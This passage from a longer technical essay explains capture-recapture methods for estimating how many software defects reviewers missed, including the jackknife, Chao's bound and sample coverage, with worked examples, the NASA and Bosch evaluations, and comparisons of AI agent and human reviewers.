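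Agents and maintainers also tended to find different kinds of bug. Wrong calculations and comparisons made up 18.5% of the agents' findings but 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes. Code that handled only some kinds of valid input made up 7.7% of the agents' findings and 18% of the fixes. Estimating each type separately would probably not be enough to correct for this, because even within a type, two Luna runs typically overlapped about six times as much with each other as with the maintainers.

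The choice of second reviewer can therefore change the estimate a lot. An average Luna run found roughly 2,350 real bugs, judging by the panel's verdicts, and 7.6% of the bugs that maintainers fixed. Treating the maintainers as the second reviewer gives 2,350 / 0.076, or about 31,000 bugs, compared with 4,600 from two Luna runs. If agents and maintainers tend to find different kinds of bugs, 31,000 is too high. Nobody knows the true total, and maintainers are not really a second reviewer, because they may know about a bug and decide not to fix it.

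In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review*, Lee, Szegda and colleagues (2026) found a similar division of labour outside software development. They used 72 statistical projects by graduate students at the University of Michigan. About five fellow students had reviewed each project, and the instructor had checked and combined their comments. Four agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but with different instructions, then reviewed the same projects.

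On average, each agent raised between 32% and 36% of the problems people had raised. All four missed the same 271 problems, most of which concerned the interpretation of results, the argument or the presentation. Lee and colleagues give the average number of human-raised problems per project for three of the four years. If the remaining year's average fell between those, people raised roughly 520 to 630 problems, and all four agents missed between 43% and 52% of them. If the agents had missed problems independently at their average rates, all four would have missed only about 19%. Giving the agents different instructions changed what they looked for, but they still missed many of the same problems.

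The agents also found problems that the students had missed, especially errors in the code, which human reviewers typically don't read closely. The agent with no special instructions raised about 15 points per project, about 12 of which the students had not raised. Since its overlap with the human reviews was 32%, the formula gives 15 / 0.32, or about 46 problems in a project that students completed in around two weeks. That is more than twice as many as the agent and the people found together. Specialization probably accounts for much of the difference, and any false alarms among the agent's points would add to it.

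The matching was uncertain too, because AI agents had also decided which comments described the same problem. The researchers checked these matches and judged 75% clearly correct, 7% wrong and the rest debatable. In one epidemic project, all four agents noticed that the code used the number of people currently infected where it should have used new infections. The closest comment in the human review was that the model's treatment of random noise might be a poor fit, which could have been a symptom of the same mistake. The matching agent recorded these as two separate problems.

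## Estimators for three or more reviewers

Estimators for three or more reviewers rely on different assumptions about the defects nobody found, and they can give very different totals for the same review.

### The table of findings

All the estimators start from a table with one row for each defect and one column for each reviewer. A 1 means that the reviewer found the defect and a 0 means that they didn't. With four reviewers, the table might begin like this (the numbers in this section are invented unless a source is named):

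| Defect | Ann | Ben | Cal | Dee | Times found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A defect that every reviewer missed would have a row of zeros, but it isn't in the table. Estimating the number of missed defects means estimating the number of these missing rows.

Most of the formulas use only a few totals. Let k be the number of reviewers, F the number of different defects they found, and T the number of 1s in the table. Let f1 be the number of defects that exactly one reviewer found (the singletons), f2 the number that exactly two found, and so on. Let f0 be the unknown number that every reviewer missed.

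Suppose four reviewers find 30 different defects, with f1 = 15 and f2 = f3 = f4 = 5. Then T is 15 + 10 + 15 + 20 = 60, so the average reviewer found 15 defects.

### Four models of who finds what

Biologists developed many models of trapping, and Briand and colleagues consider four of them suitable for reviews. The four models differ in which factors can change a reviewer's chance of finding a defect.

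| Model | What the chance depends on |
|---|---|
| M0 | Nothing: it is the same for every reviewer and every defect |
| Mt | The reviewer |
| Mh | The defect |
| Mth | Both |

The t stands for time, because differences between reviewers correspond to differences between trapping days, and the h stands for heterogeneity, meaning that some defects are harder to find than others. In Mth, the chance that a reviewer finds a defect is a number for the reviewer multiplied by a number for the defect. A reviewer who is twice as likely as another to find one defect is therefore twice as likely to find every other defect. Briand and colleagues point out that even this model doesn't describe reviewers who specialize in different types of defect.

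A model only describes how the table came about. Estimating N also requires a formula, and there can be several for the same model.

### If every defect is equally easy to find

Under M0, each entry in the table is a 1 with the same probability p. If the document has N defects, the full table, including the missing rows, has kN entries, of which T are 1s. The likelihood of the result is then proportional to

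N! / (N − F)! × p^T × (1 − p)^(kN − T).

For any given N, the best value of p is T/(kN), which is simply the share of 1s in the full table. A good approximation to the most likely N then comes from solving

F = N × [1 − (1 − T/(kN))^k].

The right-hand side is the number of different defects that k reviewers should find between them at that detection rate. There is no simple formula for N, but trying a few values is enough. If N is 33, each reviewer found about 45% of the defects, and four such reviewers should together find 91%, or 30. The solution is 32.9, so the reviewers missed about 3 defects. (Maximizing the likelihood itself over whole numbers gives 32.)

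Mt replaces the average detection rate with a separate rate for each reviewer. If the reviewers found n1, n2 and so on, the equation becomes

F = N × [1 − (1 − n1/N) × (1 − n2/N) × … × (1 − nk/N)].

With two reviewers, this reduces to the Lincoln-Petersen estimator. Allowing for differences in skill makes little difference in the example, where the estimated total is 33 defects if each of the four reviewers found 15, and 32 if they found 24, 16, 12 and 8.

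These estimates are probably too low, because M0 fits the example badly. If all the defects were equally easy to find, about 10 should have turned up once, 12 twice, 7 three times and 1 four times. The actual counts are 15, 5, 5 and 5, with too many defects found by only one reviewer or by all four. Differences in reviewers' skill can't explain this, since they would make the defects' counts more alike. Some defects were probably harder to find than others, although conversation between reviewers could also have contributed.

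### The jackknife

The jackknife, which Burnham and Overton published in 1978, is an estimator for Mh. It is based on how many defects the team would have lost with one reviewer fewer. Leaving out Ann, for example, removes the defects that only she found. The four reviewers have 15 such singletons in total, so leaving one reviewer out loses an average of 15/4 = 3.75 defects. Three reviewers would therefore have found 26.25 defects on average, instead of 30.

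The simplest version assumes that the number of missed defects is inversely proportional to the number of reviewers. If four reviewers miss x defects, three miss 4x/3. The difference is x/3, which has to equal 3.75, so x is 11.25 and the total is about 41. In general,

N = F + f1 × (k − 1)/k.

With four reviewers, this first-order jackknife can't give an estimate above 1.75 times the number of defects found, because f1 can't be larger than F. Suppose a document has 100 equally difficult defects and each reviewer finds only 10% of them. Together they find about 34, from which the jackknife estimates a total of 56, while M0 would estimate about 100.

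Higher-order versions of the jackknife also use f2, f3 and so on, and assume a more complicated relationship between the number of reviewers and the number of defects missed. The second-order jackknife gives 47 in the main example. El-Emam and Laitenberger used a statistical test to choose among versions up to the fifth order.

### Chao's lower bound

The statistician Anne Chao used a different argument, which compares the singletons with the defects found twice. If every defect were equally easy to find and reviewers seldom found any particular one, f0/f1 would be about half of f1/f2. Rearranging this gives f0 = f1²/(2 × f2), and so

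N = F + f1²/(2 × f2).

In the example, this is 30 + 225/10 = 52.5.

When defects vary in difficulty, those nobody found tend to be harder to find than those one or two people found, so extrapolating from the easier ones gives too low an estimate. Chao proved in 1987 that this holds for any pattern of difficulty, and Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, describe the result as a lower bound on population size. The more the defects differ in difficulty, the further the true total can lie above this bound.

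With only four reviewers, the formula needs a correction to be a true lower bound. The exact inequality multiplies the second term by (k − 1)/k. This factor is close to 1 with fifty trapping days, but here it is 3/4, which lowers the estimate to 47. In Link's example from the previous section, 65 defects could have come from a total of 85 or 128. The corrected formula gives 81, which is below both totals, but the uncorrected one gives 87, which is above the smaller total.

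The bound also applies only to average counts, and the counts from a single review can differ from the average by chance. If one of the five defects found twice had been found only once, f1 would be 16 and f2 would be 4, and the simple estimate would rise from 52.5 to 62. If no defect were found exactly twice, the formula would divide by zero. A common alternative replaces f1²/(2 × f2) with f1 × (f1 − 1)/(2 × (f2 + 1)), which gives 47.5 in the example.

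As with an estimate from easy planted defects, a high minimum is a good reason to review again, but a low one is only a weak reason to stop.

### Sample coverage

Suppose we give every defect a weight equal to its average chance of being found. Sample coverage, C, is the share of the total weight that belongs to the defects found. If all the defects are equally easy to find, they have the same weight and C is F/N, so N = F/C.

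Coverage is easier to estimate than N. Of the 60 reports in the example, 15 concern a defect that no other reviewer reported. A quarter of what a typical reviewer found was therefore new compared with the other three lists. This suggests that the defects found account for about three quarters of the weight, or in general

C = 1 − f1/T.

The estimated total is 30/0.75 = 40.

If difficulty varies, easy defects are overrepresented among those found and have more than their share of the weight. F/C is then too low. Chao, Lee and Jeng (1992) dealt with this by adding a term:

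N = F/C + (f1/C) × γ².

Here γ² measures how much the defects vary in their chance of being found, and the analyst estimates it from how often the same defect appears on several lists. If each reviewer found 15 defects, γ² is about 0.48 and the estimate rises from 40 to 50. Chao and her colleagues proposed three ways of estimating C. The version in the most widely used software divides by k − 2, so it always fails with two reviewers.

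### Why singletons matter so much

The simple versions of the four estimators give the following results.

| Estimator | Estimated total | Estimated number missed | Role of the singletons |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 likelihood | 33 | 3 | No separate role |
| Sample coverage | 40 | 10 | Divided by T |
| First-order jackknife | 41 | 11 | Multiplied by 3/4 |
| Chao | 52.5 | 22.5 | Squared |

The estimated number missed ranges from 3 to 22 on the same evidence, and the singletons cause most of the disagreement. In another example, four reviewers also find 30 defects and make 60 reports, but f1 is 10, f2 is 12, f3 is 6 and f4 is 2. M0 still gives 33, because it uses only F and T. Coverage now gives 36, the jackknife 37.5 and Chao's formula 34, so the four estimates differ by less than five defects.

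Singletons deserve attention because a defect that three of the four reviewers missed is the closest thing in the table to one that all four missed. They are also the entries most likely to be wrong. A false alarm usually comes from only one reviewer. If five of the 15 singletons in the main example were false alarms, removing them would reduce Chao's estimate of the number missed from 22.5 to 10. Failing to notice that two reports describe the same defect distorts the estimate even more, because it turns one defect found twice into two singletons. One such mistake would raise the estimate from 22.5 to 36. A team with limited time for checking should therefore start with the singletons.

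*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) uses the share of singletons among the different items found, called fragility, as a warning sign. The higher the share, the more an estimate is likely to change with a slightly different sample. The share is 50% in the main example and 33% in the other.

The poor fit is a reason to reject the M0 estimate of 33, but the table doesn't show which of the other estimates is best. Ahrefors and colleagues found that most evaluations in software engineering recommended the jackknife, while *Investigation of the Effect of the Number of Inspectors* favored coverage estimators.

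### Grouping the defects

Software engineers have also tried to adapt the equal-difficulty models to reviews. Vander Wiel and Votta suggested grouping defects of similar difficulty and estimating each group separately. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, 1995) proposed two ways to form the groups from the table itself. The percentage filter separates defects found by more than a chosen share of the reviewers from the rest, and the extreme filter separates the singletons from all other defects.

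The choice of threshold can determine the result. With a threshold of 60% in the main example, the easy group contains the 10 defects that three or four people found, and M0 estimates that the review missed none of this group. The hard group contains the other 20, and M0 estimates its total at 42. The combined estimate is 52, about the same as Chao's. With a threshold of 40%, the hard group contains only the singletons, which have no overlap, so there is no finite estimate.

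Wohlin and colleagues therefore add an "experience factor", a correction based on earlier reviews. This makes the method usable, but it again requires records of those reviews. Calling a defect hard because few people found it in this review is also somewhat circular, since reviewers miss some easy defects by chance.

### Fitting a curve

Wohlin and Runeson (1998), in *Defect Content Estimations from Review Data*, tried to avoid the capture models altogether. In their detection profile method, the team sorts the defects by how many reviewers found them, starting with the most, and plots the counts as a descending series. It then fits the curve

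m = A × e^(−bx),

where m is the number of reviewers who found defect number x in the sorted list. The estimated total is the last x at which the curve is still at or above 0.5, halfway between a defect that one person found and a defect that nobody found.

For the main example, the plot has five 4s, five 3s, five 2s and fifteen 1s. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of these counts gives A = 4.35 and b = 0.061. The curve falls below 0.5 just after defect 35, so the method estimates that 5 defects are missing. The plot is easy to explain to people who don't know statistics, but the estimate depends heavily on the cut-off. Using 0.25 instead of 0.5 would raise the estimated total from 35 to 47.

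The method can go badly wrong when there are no singletons. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method* (Briand, El Emam and Freimut, 1998) describes a review of a NASA requirements document in which five people found 13 of 15 defects, each noticed by at least two of them. The fitted curve starts high and declines so slowly that it doesn't fall below 0.5 until about defect 28, although so much overlap should suggest that few defects are left. The jackknife would estimate that none are.

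Briand and colleagues proposed using the exponential curve only if f1 ≥ f2 ≥ f3 and so on, and a straight line otherwise. The counts in the main example meet this condition. Briand and colleagues also proposed choosing the curve over the jackknife if the curve explains more than 80% of the variation in the counts and the fit is statistically significant. The curve in the example explains 86%, so the team would report 35 defects rather than 41. However, a curve that fits the defects people found may not continue in the same way for the defects they missed.

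### Reviewers who collaborate or specialize

Ebrahimi (1997), in *On the statistical analysis of the number of errors remaining*, dropped the assumption of independence instead. His model extends Mt to reviewers who collaborate or who specialize in different types of defect. If the reviewers do neither, Briand and colleagues expect the model to give about the same result as Mt.

A third reviewer's findings can reveal such dependence. Suppose Cal found 20 defects, and Ann found 12 of them and Ben 10. If Ann and Ben worked independently and Cal's defects are equally easy to find, they should both have found about 12 × 10/20 = 6 of the 20. An overlap of nine would suggest collaboration, and an overlap of three would suggest specialization.

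However, Ann and Ben could also have nine defects in common because some defects were easier than others for both of them to find. The table would look much the same under either explanation. Any correction also has to assume that Ann's and Ben's findings are related in the same way for the defects Cal missed as for those Cal found. Chun (2006) takes a similar approach in *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model*, using the correlations between all pairs of reviewers.

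### How likely is the next reviewer to find something new?

A team deciding whether to pay for another review could ask how many new defects that review is likely to find, and may not need to know how many exist in total. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, traces this question to the naturalist Alexander Corbet. In the early 1940s, after two years of trapping butterflies in British Malaya, Corbet asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species a return expedition might find. Eriksson distinguishes between the number of bugs in a program and the number people will encounter in a given period.

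Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a simple answer for a single further observation during their wartime work on codes. If n observations include f1 species seen exactly once, the chance that the next observation is a new species is about

f1/n.

The reasoning is the same as for sample coverage. If we remove each of the n observations in turn and treat it as the next one, it is new in f1 of the n cases.

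In 2018 Marcel Böhme proposed treating automated software testing as species discovery in this sense. Each input that a fuzzer generates is like a trapped animal, and each distinct behaviour of the program, such as reaching a new piece of code or crashing, is like a species. Suppose a fuzzer has run a million inputs and 20 behaviours have each appeared exactly once. The chance that the next input produces a new behaviour is about 20 in a million, or 1 in 50,000. If every undiscovered bug would show up as a new behaviour, the chance that the next input reveals one is no higher than this. The tester can stop when the chance is small enough. The estimate assumes that later inputs are like the earlier ones, which may not hold for fuzzers that use their discoveries to decide what to try next.

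In the main example, the chance that the next report is new is 15/60, or 25%. A fifth reviewer who reports 15 defects should therefore find about 3.75 new ones. Good and Toulmin extended the estimate to longer searches in 1956. If the further effort is r times the effort so far, the expected number of new defects is

r × f1 − r² × f2 + r³ × f3 − r⁴ × f4 + …

For a fifth reviewer, r is 1/4 and the formula gives 3.5. For four more reviewers, r is 1 and it gives 15 − 5 + 5 − 5 = 10. For eight more, r is 2 and it gives −30, which is impossible. Eriksson shows that the formula is close to the best possible when r is at most 1, but for larger r, the powers of r magnify small chance variations in the counts.

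Predicting further ahead requires an assumption about the rarest items. One option is a power law, which assumes an endless supply of ever rarer species. Eriksson recommends estimating its exponent as α = f1/F, a ratio that Corbet had already noticed was roughly constant over time. The expected number of new finds is then F × [(1 + r)^α − 1].

| Further reviewers | New defects, M0 | New defects, Good–Toulmin | New defects, power law |
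|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 10 | 12 |
| 12 | 2.9 | unusable | 30 |

These predictions are easy to test, unlike an estimate of the total. If a fifth reviewer finds four new defects, M0 will look even less plausible. But the result would barely help to choose between the other two methods, whose predictions differ only for later reviewers.

Reviews also differ from the classical problem, in which each observation is a separate random draw, because a reviewer produces a whole list of defects that may be related. Eriksson's version of the problem allows for this by treating each set of observations as one draw. Many of the error bounds still apply if there is a limit to how many items a set can contain, but the prediction intervals do not, because Eriksson proves them only for observations of at most one item. A team can use the formula to predict how much the next reviewer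 will find, but it has no established way to put a range around that prediction.

### A small chance and many remaining defects

The chance of finding a new defect depends on the number of undiscovered defects multiplied by the chance of finding each one. A low chance can therefore mean that few defects remain, or that many remain but each is hard to find.

In an example they use for a different purpose, Vipulanandan and colleagues asked a language model the same question about oil producers 15 times. They got six different answers, three of which appeared only once, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance of a new answer is 3/15, or 20%. That is close to the 21% they assumed as the true chance for their test, made up of 21 unseen answers with a 1% chance each. But two answers appeared twice, so Chao's formula gives 3²/(2 × 2), or about two unseen answers instead of 21. They propose a correction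 that moves an estimate towards 50% when singletons are common. Here it changed the 20% to 20.4%, and it would not help with the number of unseen answers.

The gap can be much larger in automated testing. In the fuzzing example, the 1 in 50,000 chance of something new could come from 20 undiscovered bugs that each have a one-in-a-million chance of appearing on a given input. If the program also had 10,000 bugs that each had a chance of one in 100 billion, they would raise the chance that the next input finds something new by only 1 in 10 million, and the expected number of singletons after a million inputs by 0.1. The tester would see no difference, but if users ran the program a billion times on similar inputs, they would encounter about 100 of those bugs.

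## How accurate the estimates were when the true number was known

Checking an estimate of the number of defects requires knowing the true number, so researchers have tested the estimators on documents with known defects or on computer-simulated reviews.

In a simulation the researcher sets the total, so it is known exactly. But the researcher also decides how hard each defect is to find and how good each reviewer is, so the results apply to real reviews only if those choices are realistic. Tests with real reviewers avoid this problem, but their total can be too low, because it counts only defects that somebody planted or found.

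The engineers at Bosch Telecom reported some real defects that were not on the researchers' list. El Emam and colleagues added these to the list and rescored everyone. The final totals of 10, 8 and 11 defects in the three modules therefore depend partly on what the engineers noticed and leave out any defect that everybody missed.

If the missing defects are hard to find, an estimator will look better than it is. Suppose a list contains 30 defects and the estimate is 24, which is 20% too low. If the document has ten more defects that nobody has ever found, the estimate is really 40% too low. (This and the other worked examples are invented unless a source is named.)

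### Eight documents at NASA

Briand and colleagues tested six estimators on data from two experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in 1994 and 1995. Twelve software professionals took part in the first experiment and 14 in the second. They read four documents of 16 to 27 pages: requirements for a cash machine (29 known defects) and a parking garage (27), and two specifications for satellite ground software (15 to 18). The experimenters revised the documents between experiments, so Briand and colleagues treated them as eight.

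The experimenters had put real defects back into the documents. These were mistakes the writers had made in the cash machine and parking garage documents, and mistakes found later in development in the satellite specifications. Researchers using these data report slightly different totals. Padberg's *Empirical Interval Estimates for the Defect Content After an Inspection* gives 30 defects for the cash machine and 28 for the parking garage.

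Six to eight people read each document, working alone. Briand and colleagues formed "virtual inspections" from every possible subset of each document's reviewers to see how accuracy depends on the number of reviewers. Six reviewers, for example, make 20 different teams of three. Across the eight documents, this gave 139 teams of two, 211 teams of three and 195 teams of four. Because many teams share members, their results are not independent, so the significance tests used only one result per document for each estimator.

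Briand and colleagues considered an estimator too inaccurate if its median relative error was more than 20% in either direction. With two or three reviewers, most estimators failed this test. The table gives the results for three of them.

| Estimator | Median relative error, two reviewers | Median relative error, three reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| M0 likelihood (all defects and reviewers alike) | −35.8% | −27.6% |
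| Mt likelihood (reviewers differ) | −44.8% | −34.5% |
| Jackknife (defects differ) | −51.7% | −27.6% |

The jackknife does badly with two reviewers partly because its estimate can't exceed one and a half times the number of defects they found. With three reviewers, an error of −27.6% would put the total for the cash machine document at 21 defects instead of 29. If the three had found 17 defects, they would expect to find 4 more when 12 remained.

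Chao's estimators for defects of unequal difficulty had median errors closer to zero, but they occasionally gave enormous overestimates. The worst estimate from three reviewers was fifteen times the true number. A team would probably notice an error that large, and Briand and colleagues suggest distrusting any Chao estimate more than about 50% above those from other methods. Chao's formula for Mh also gave no estimate in 13% of the reviews with fewer than four reviewers, compared with 0.5% for the jackknife.

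With four or more reviewers, the Mh estimators had median errors of 5% to 16%. Briand and colleagues recommended the jackknife, which always gave an estimate with teams of this size and was less prone to extreme overestimates. Individual estimates still varied considerably and tended to be too low.

Allowing for differences between defects improved the estimates more than allowing for differences between reviewers. This may be because the reviewers were all experienced NASA professionals, and Briand and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for teams that include beginners. When they repeated the analysis with random subsets of the defects, having more defects helped up to about 12 but made little difference after that.

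### Correcting for past errors

If an estimator is usually 27.6% too low, a team could try dividing its estimates by 0.724. More generally, if m is the median relative error in past reviews, the corrected estimate is

N_corrected = N_estimated / (1 + m).

Briand and colleagues tested this correction for two and three reviewers. For each document, they calculated m from the other seven. When they pooled the three-reviewer results for all the documents, the median error was close to zero, and more than half of the corrected jackknife estimates were within 20% of the true number.

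The results for individual documents were much worse. The corrected estimates were still too low where the originals had been far too low, and too high where the originals had been only slightly low. For example, if the estimates for two documents are 45% and 5% too low, dividing both by 0.724 leaves the first 24% too low and makes the second 31% too high. These errors nearly cancel when the results are pooled, but the team working on each document still has a wrong estimate.

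The correction also magnifies random variation, because it multiplies every estimate by the same factor. The increase is largest for the estimators that need the most correction. For the jackknife with two reviewers, the standard deviation of the relative error within a document rose from about 18 to 35 percentage points.

The correction fails partly because reviews differ so much. According to Padberg's figures, reviewers of one satellite specification found 6 of its 18 defects in 1994, while reviewers of the revised version found all 15 in 1995. A correction that suits the 1994 review would be badly wrong for the 1995 one.

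### Whether the estimate leads to the right decision

A team that only wants to decide whether to hold a second review may not need an accurate total. Suppose it wants its reviews to find at least 57% of the defects, and the reviewers find 20 of the 30 in a document, or 67%. An estimator that is 20% too low gives a total of 24, so the team believes the reviewers found 83%. It passes the document, which is the right decision because the true figure is also above 57%. If the reviewers had found only 10 and the estimate were 90, the team would rightly hold a second review, even though the estimate was three times the true total. El-Emam and Laitenberger use examples like these to argue that researchers should test the decisions as well as the estimates.

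The size of the error still matters when the detection rate is not far from the threshold. If the true detection rate is d and the relative error of the estimate is e, the team calculates a detection rate of d / (1 + e). It passes the document if this is at least the threshold Q, and therefore if

d ≥ Q × (1 + e).

With Q = 57% and e = −20%, any review that finds at least 46% of the defects will pass, so the decision is wrong when the true share of defects found is between 46% and 57%. With e = −50%, it is wrong when the true share is between 28.5% and 57%. An underestimate can let a poor review pass, but it can never cause an unnecessary second review.

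El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated two-person reviews of a program with 30 defects. They varied the number of hard defects, how much harder these were than the rest, and each reviewer's ability, and simulated 1,000 reviews for each of the 48 combinations. They compared each estimator's decisions about whether to hold a second review, at detection-rate thresholds of 57% and 70%, with the usual practice of never holding one.

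The researchers recommended Chapman's estimator, the corrected version of Lincoln-Petersen, mainly because it always gives an estimate and using it to decide whether to pass a document usually worked better than passing every document. The jackknife was useless for this decision because its estimate cannot exceed one and a half times the number of defects found, so the estimated detection rate is always at least 67%. With the threshold at 57%, every document passed in all 48 conditions.

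The table shows how often Chapman's estimator led to the right decision in five of the conditions. The original study does not include the last column, which follows from the one before it because a second review is right whenever passing is wrong.

| Chance that each reviewer finds a defect | Expected share found by both together | Median relative error | Right decision using Chapman | Right decision if always passing | Right decision if always reviewing again |
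|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72% for all defects | 92% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 45% for all defects | 70% | −3% | 82% | 91% | 9% |
| 30% for all defects | 51% | −13% | 43% | 19% | 81% |
| 18% for all defects | 33% | −33% | 62% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 72% for 10 defects, 8% for 20 | 41% | −53% | 2% | 0.3% | 99.7% |

Chapman's estimator does worst in the last row, where two thirds of the defects are hard to find. The reviewers find about 12 defects and the estimated total is usually about 14, so the team believes it has found nearly all of them. In the row above, the estimate leads to the right decision more often, but it is hardly more informative than a coin toss. With so few matches, the estimates vary widely, and many are high enough by chance to trigger a second review. El-Emam and Laitenberger acknowledge that it is unsatisfactory to rely on an estimator's bias and imprecision to reach the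 right decision.

At the 57% threshold, Chapman's estimator led to the correct decision 47% of the time, averaged over the published results for all 48 conditions. Always passing would have been correct 24% of the time, and always reviewing again 76%. Reviewing again did so well because most of the conditions had poor reviewers, who in 38 of the 48 could expect to find less than 57% of the defects. A company whose reviews were usually good would do better by always passing than by always reviewing again.

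Chapman's estimator was right 81% of the time on average in the ten conditions where the reviewers could expect to find more than 57% of the defects, but only 38% of the time in the other 38 conditions. It therefore missed most of the poor reviews, which were the ones a team would use it to detect.

El-Emam and Laitenberger say that users may find a decision accuracy below 70% hard to accept. Chapman's estimator reached 70% in only 8 of the 48 conditions with the lower threshold and 16 of the 48 with the higher one. It was slightly worse than always passing in 8 conditions with the lower threshold and 4 with the higher one, mostly where the reviewers were good. It clearly did better than the other estimators, but the simulation is weak support for relying on it.

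El-Emam and Laitenberger's conclusion that Chapman's estimator is a reasonable choice for two reviewers contradicts an earlier study they helped write. In *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) found no model accurate enough with fewer than four reviewers. El-Emam and Laitenberger attribute the difference to the wider range of conditions in their simulation. They also asked an easier question, which contributed to the difference, since an estimate can be far off and still be on the right side of a threshold.

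Another weakness of measuring only the share of correct decisions is that it counts both kinds of mistake equally. For most teams, passing a document full of defects probably costs more than an unnecessary second review. A team that knew both costs could choose a stricter threshold, and Briand and colleagues recommend choosing an estimator by cost wherever such data are available.

### Other tests and other remedies

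Wohlin and colleagues ran the first objective experiment, using a text with 38 planted spelling and grammar errors instead of a software document. The likelihood estimator for Mt underestimated the total. Their percentage filter, set at 40%, improved the estimate but left it too low. Their extreme filter, which separates out the errors found by only one reviewer, made it too high. They concluded that filtering combined with their experience factor was an improvement.

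Runeson and Wohlin (1998), in *An Experimental Evaluation of an Experience-Based Capture-Recapture Method in Software Code Inspections*, then tested this approach on C programs with 16 to 35 defects. It did significantly better than the ordinary Mt estimator, which this time consistently overestimated. They attributed the overestimates to the reviewers having already found nearly all the defects. An estimate can't be lower than the number found, so in that situation any large error has to be an overestimate.

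Runeson and Wohlin successfully used past data to adjust how they treated groups of defects. The correction at NASA, which multiplied the final estimate by a constant, failed. Any correction based on experience is likely to work best when the next review resembles the earlier ones.

Simulations and experiments have also given different results for the jackknife. Vander Wiel and Votta simulated five reviewers and a document with 100 defects, and found that the jackknife often severely overestimated the number of defects and did worse than the Mt estimator. Briand and colleagues found no such tendency in the NASA data. They suggest that the estimators' assumptions fail more severely in real reviews with few defects than in a simulation with many.

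The recommended number of reviewers is not settled either. Briand and colleagues mention a 1998 study by Miller in which some estimators worked reasonably well with three reviewers. *Investigation of the Effect of the Number of Inspectors*, from North Dakota State University, used inspection data with different numbers and types of reviewers to find how many were needed for estimates within 5% to 20% of the true total. The sample-coverage estimators needed the fewest reviewers. This partly agrees with the NASA results, where a coverage estimator had one of the smallest median errors but sometimes overestimated badly.

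A 95% interval should contain the true number in about 95% of reviews, but it may not if the estimator is biased. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson examined this in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections* (2002), using data from two further inspection experiments. They repeated an earlier study, confirmed its conclusions, and identified the conditions in which the intervals could be trusted. They also tested intervals that assume a log-normal distribution, which nobody had tried on inspection data before. These extend further above the estimate than below it, which suits a quantity that can't be less than the number of defects found.

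Padberg tried to learn the estimate from past reviews instead. The method records the share of defects that the team found in each past review and the spread between the best and worst reviewers' detection rates. For a new review, it calculates what these two values would be for each possible total number of defects, then checks how often that combination occurred in the past.

In Padberg's example, six reviewers found 9, 7, 6, 13, 9 and 6 defects, which came to 23 different defects in total. Padberg compared possible totals by counting how many of 15 past reviews had the same combination of features. A total of 25, which would mean the team had found 92% of the defects, matched only one past review. The most likely totals were 29 and 33 through 38, which matched three each, and the true total was 30.

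Padberg tested the method on 16 reviews from the NASA experiments, estimating the number of defects for each review from the other 15. Some of the estimates had low confidence, so Padberg divided the data by subject and repeated the test. The average absolute error in one half was 6.6%. Confidence was still low in the other half, so Padberg discarded those estimates.

The warning about when not to trust an estimate is valuable, and it is clearer than any the methods above give. But the 6.6% figure comes from only about eight reviews, and Padberg made the division after seeing the first results. The 16 reviews cover only four documents, so the data used to estimate one review included other reviews of the same document. A new document would be a harder test. The method also requires the true totals for past reviews, for which Padberg's practical substitute is the number of defects known after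 later development and maintenance.

### The reviewers' own estimates

At Bosch Telecom, the engineers' own estimates had a median relative error of zero, which looks better than any of these methods. But with 30 people and such varied answers, that median is uncertain by roughly 15 percentage points either way. The engineers tended to overestimate the total in one module and underestimate it in another, although the difference was not statistically significant.

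The middle half of the errors ranged from −25% to +21%. If the errors are roughly normally distributed, apart from the one extreme overestimate, that range corresponds to a typical error of about a third of the true total. The jackknife with three reviewers at NASA also had a typical error of about a third, counting both bias and spread. The comparison is rough because the people and documents were different. It suggests that one engineer's opinion may be about as accurate as a formula that needs three reviewers, but not that the opinion is reliable.

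Some other evidence suggests that people can judge their own reviews. El Emam and colleagues cite a 1985 doctoral thesis by Selby in which code readers estimated the share of faults they had found, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual shares. But a high correlation doesn't rule out bias. If every reader overestimated their share by 20 percentage points, the correlation would be perfect even though every estimate was wrong.

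El Emam and colleagues also tested whether the engineers' estimates led to the right decision about a second review. Using the estimates was almost never worse than passing every document without a second review, and it was much better when the threshold was strict. But as in the two-person simulation, passing every document is easy to beat with a strict threshold, because most documents then need a second review. They also didn't compare the engineers' estimates with capture-recapture estimates for the same reviews, so their study can't establish which method is better.

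The engineers had just read 375 to 666 lines of code with a checklist, and each module had at most 11 known defects. Someone who has found five defects in such a module only needs to judge whether a few or many remain. Judging one's own performance may be harder on a long document. El Emam and colleagues advise using opinion as a starting point, which makes most sense for a team of one or two reviewers, because the formulas are weakest with so few people.

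### Use in industry

Few companies seem to have used the estimates in ordinary work. Apart from Bell Labs, El-Emam and Laitenberger mention telecommunications projects that used capture-recapture and a German insurance company that used the detection profile method. The insurer, Allianz, tried it while preparing its software for the euro. In 1999, El-Emam and Laitenberger saw these cases as signs of growing adoption. Five years later, Ahrefors and colleagues still saw too little practical experience with the estimates. They proposed an inspection process in which a team would use them at certain points to decide what to do next.

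The number of reviewers is probably one obstacle. El-Emam and Laitenberger cite an experiment by Porter and colleagues in which two people found more defects in code than one, but four found hardly more than two. A company that follows this evidence will use two reviewers, but Briand and colleagues recommend at least four for a usable estimate. The extra reviewers would mainly improve the estimate, and Briand and colleagues think adding them may be worthwhile when quality control is especially important.

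## What planted errors show about AI reviewers

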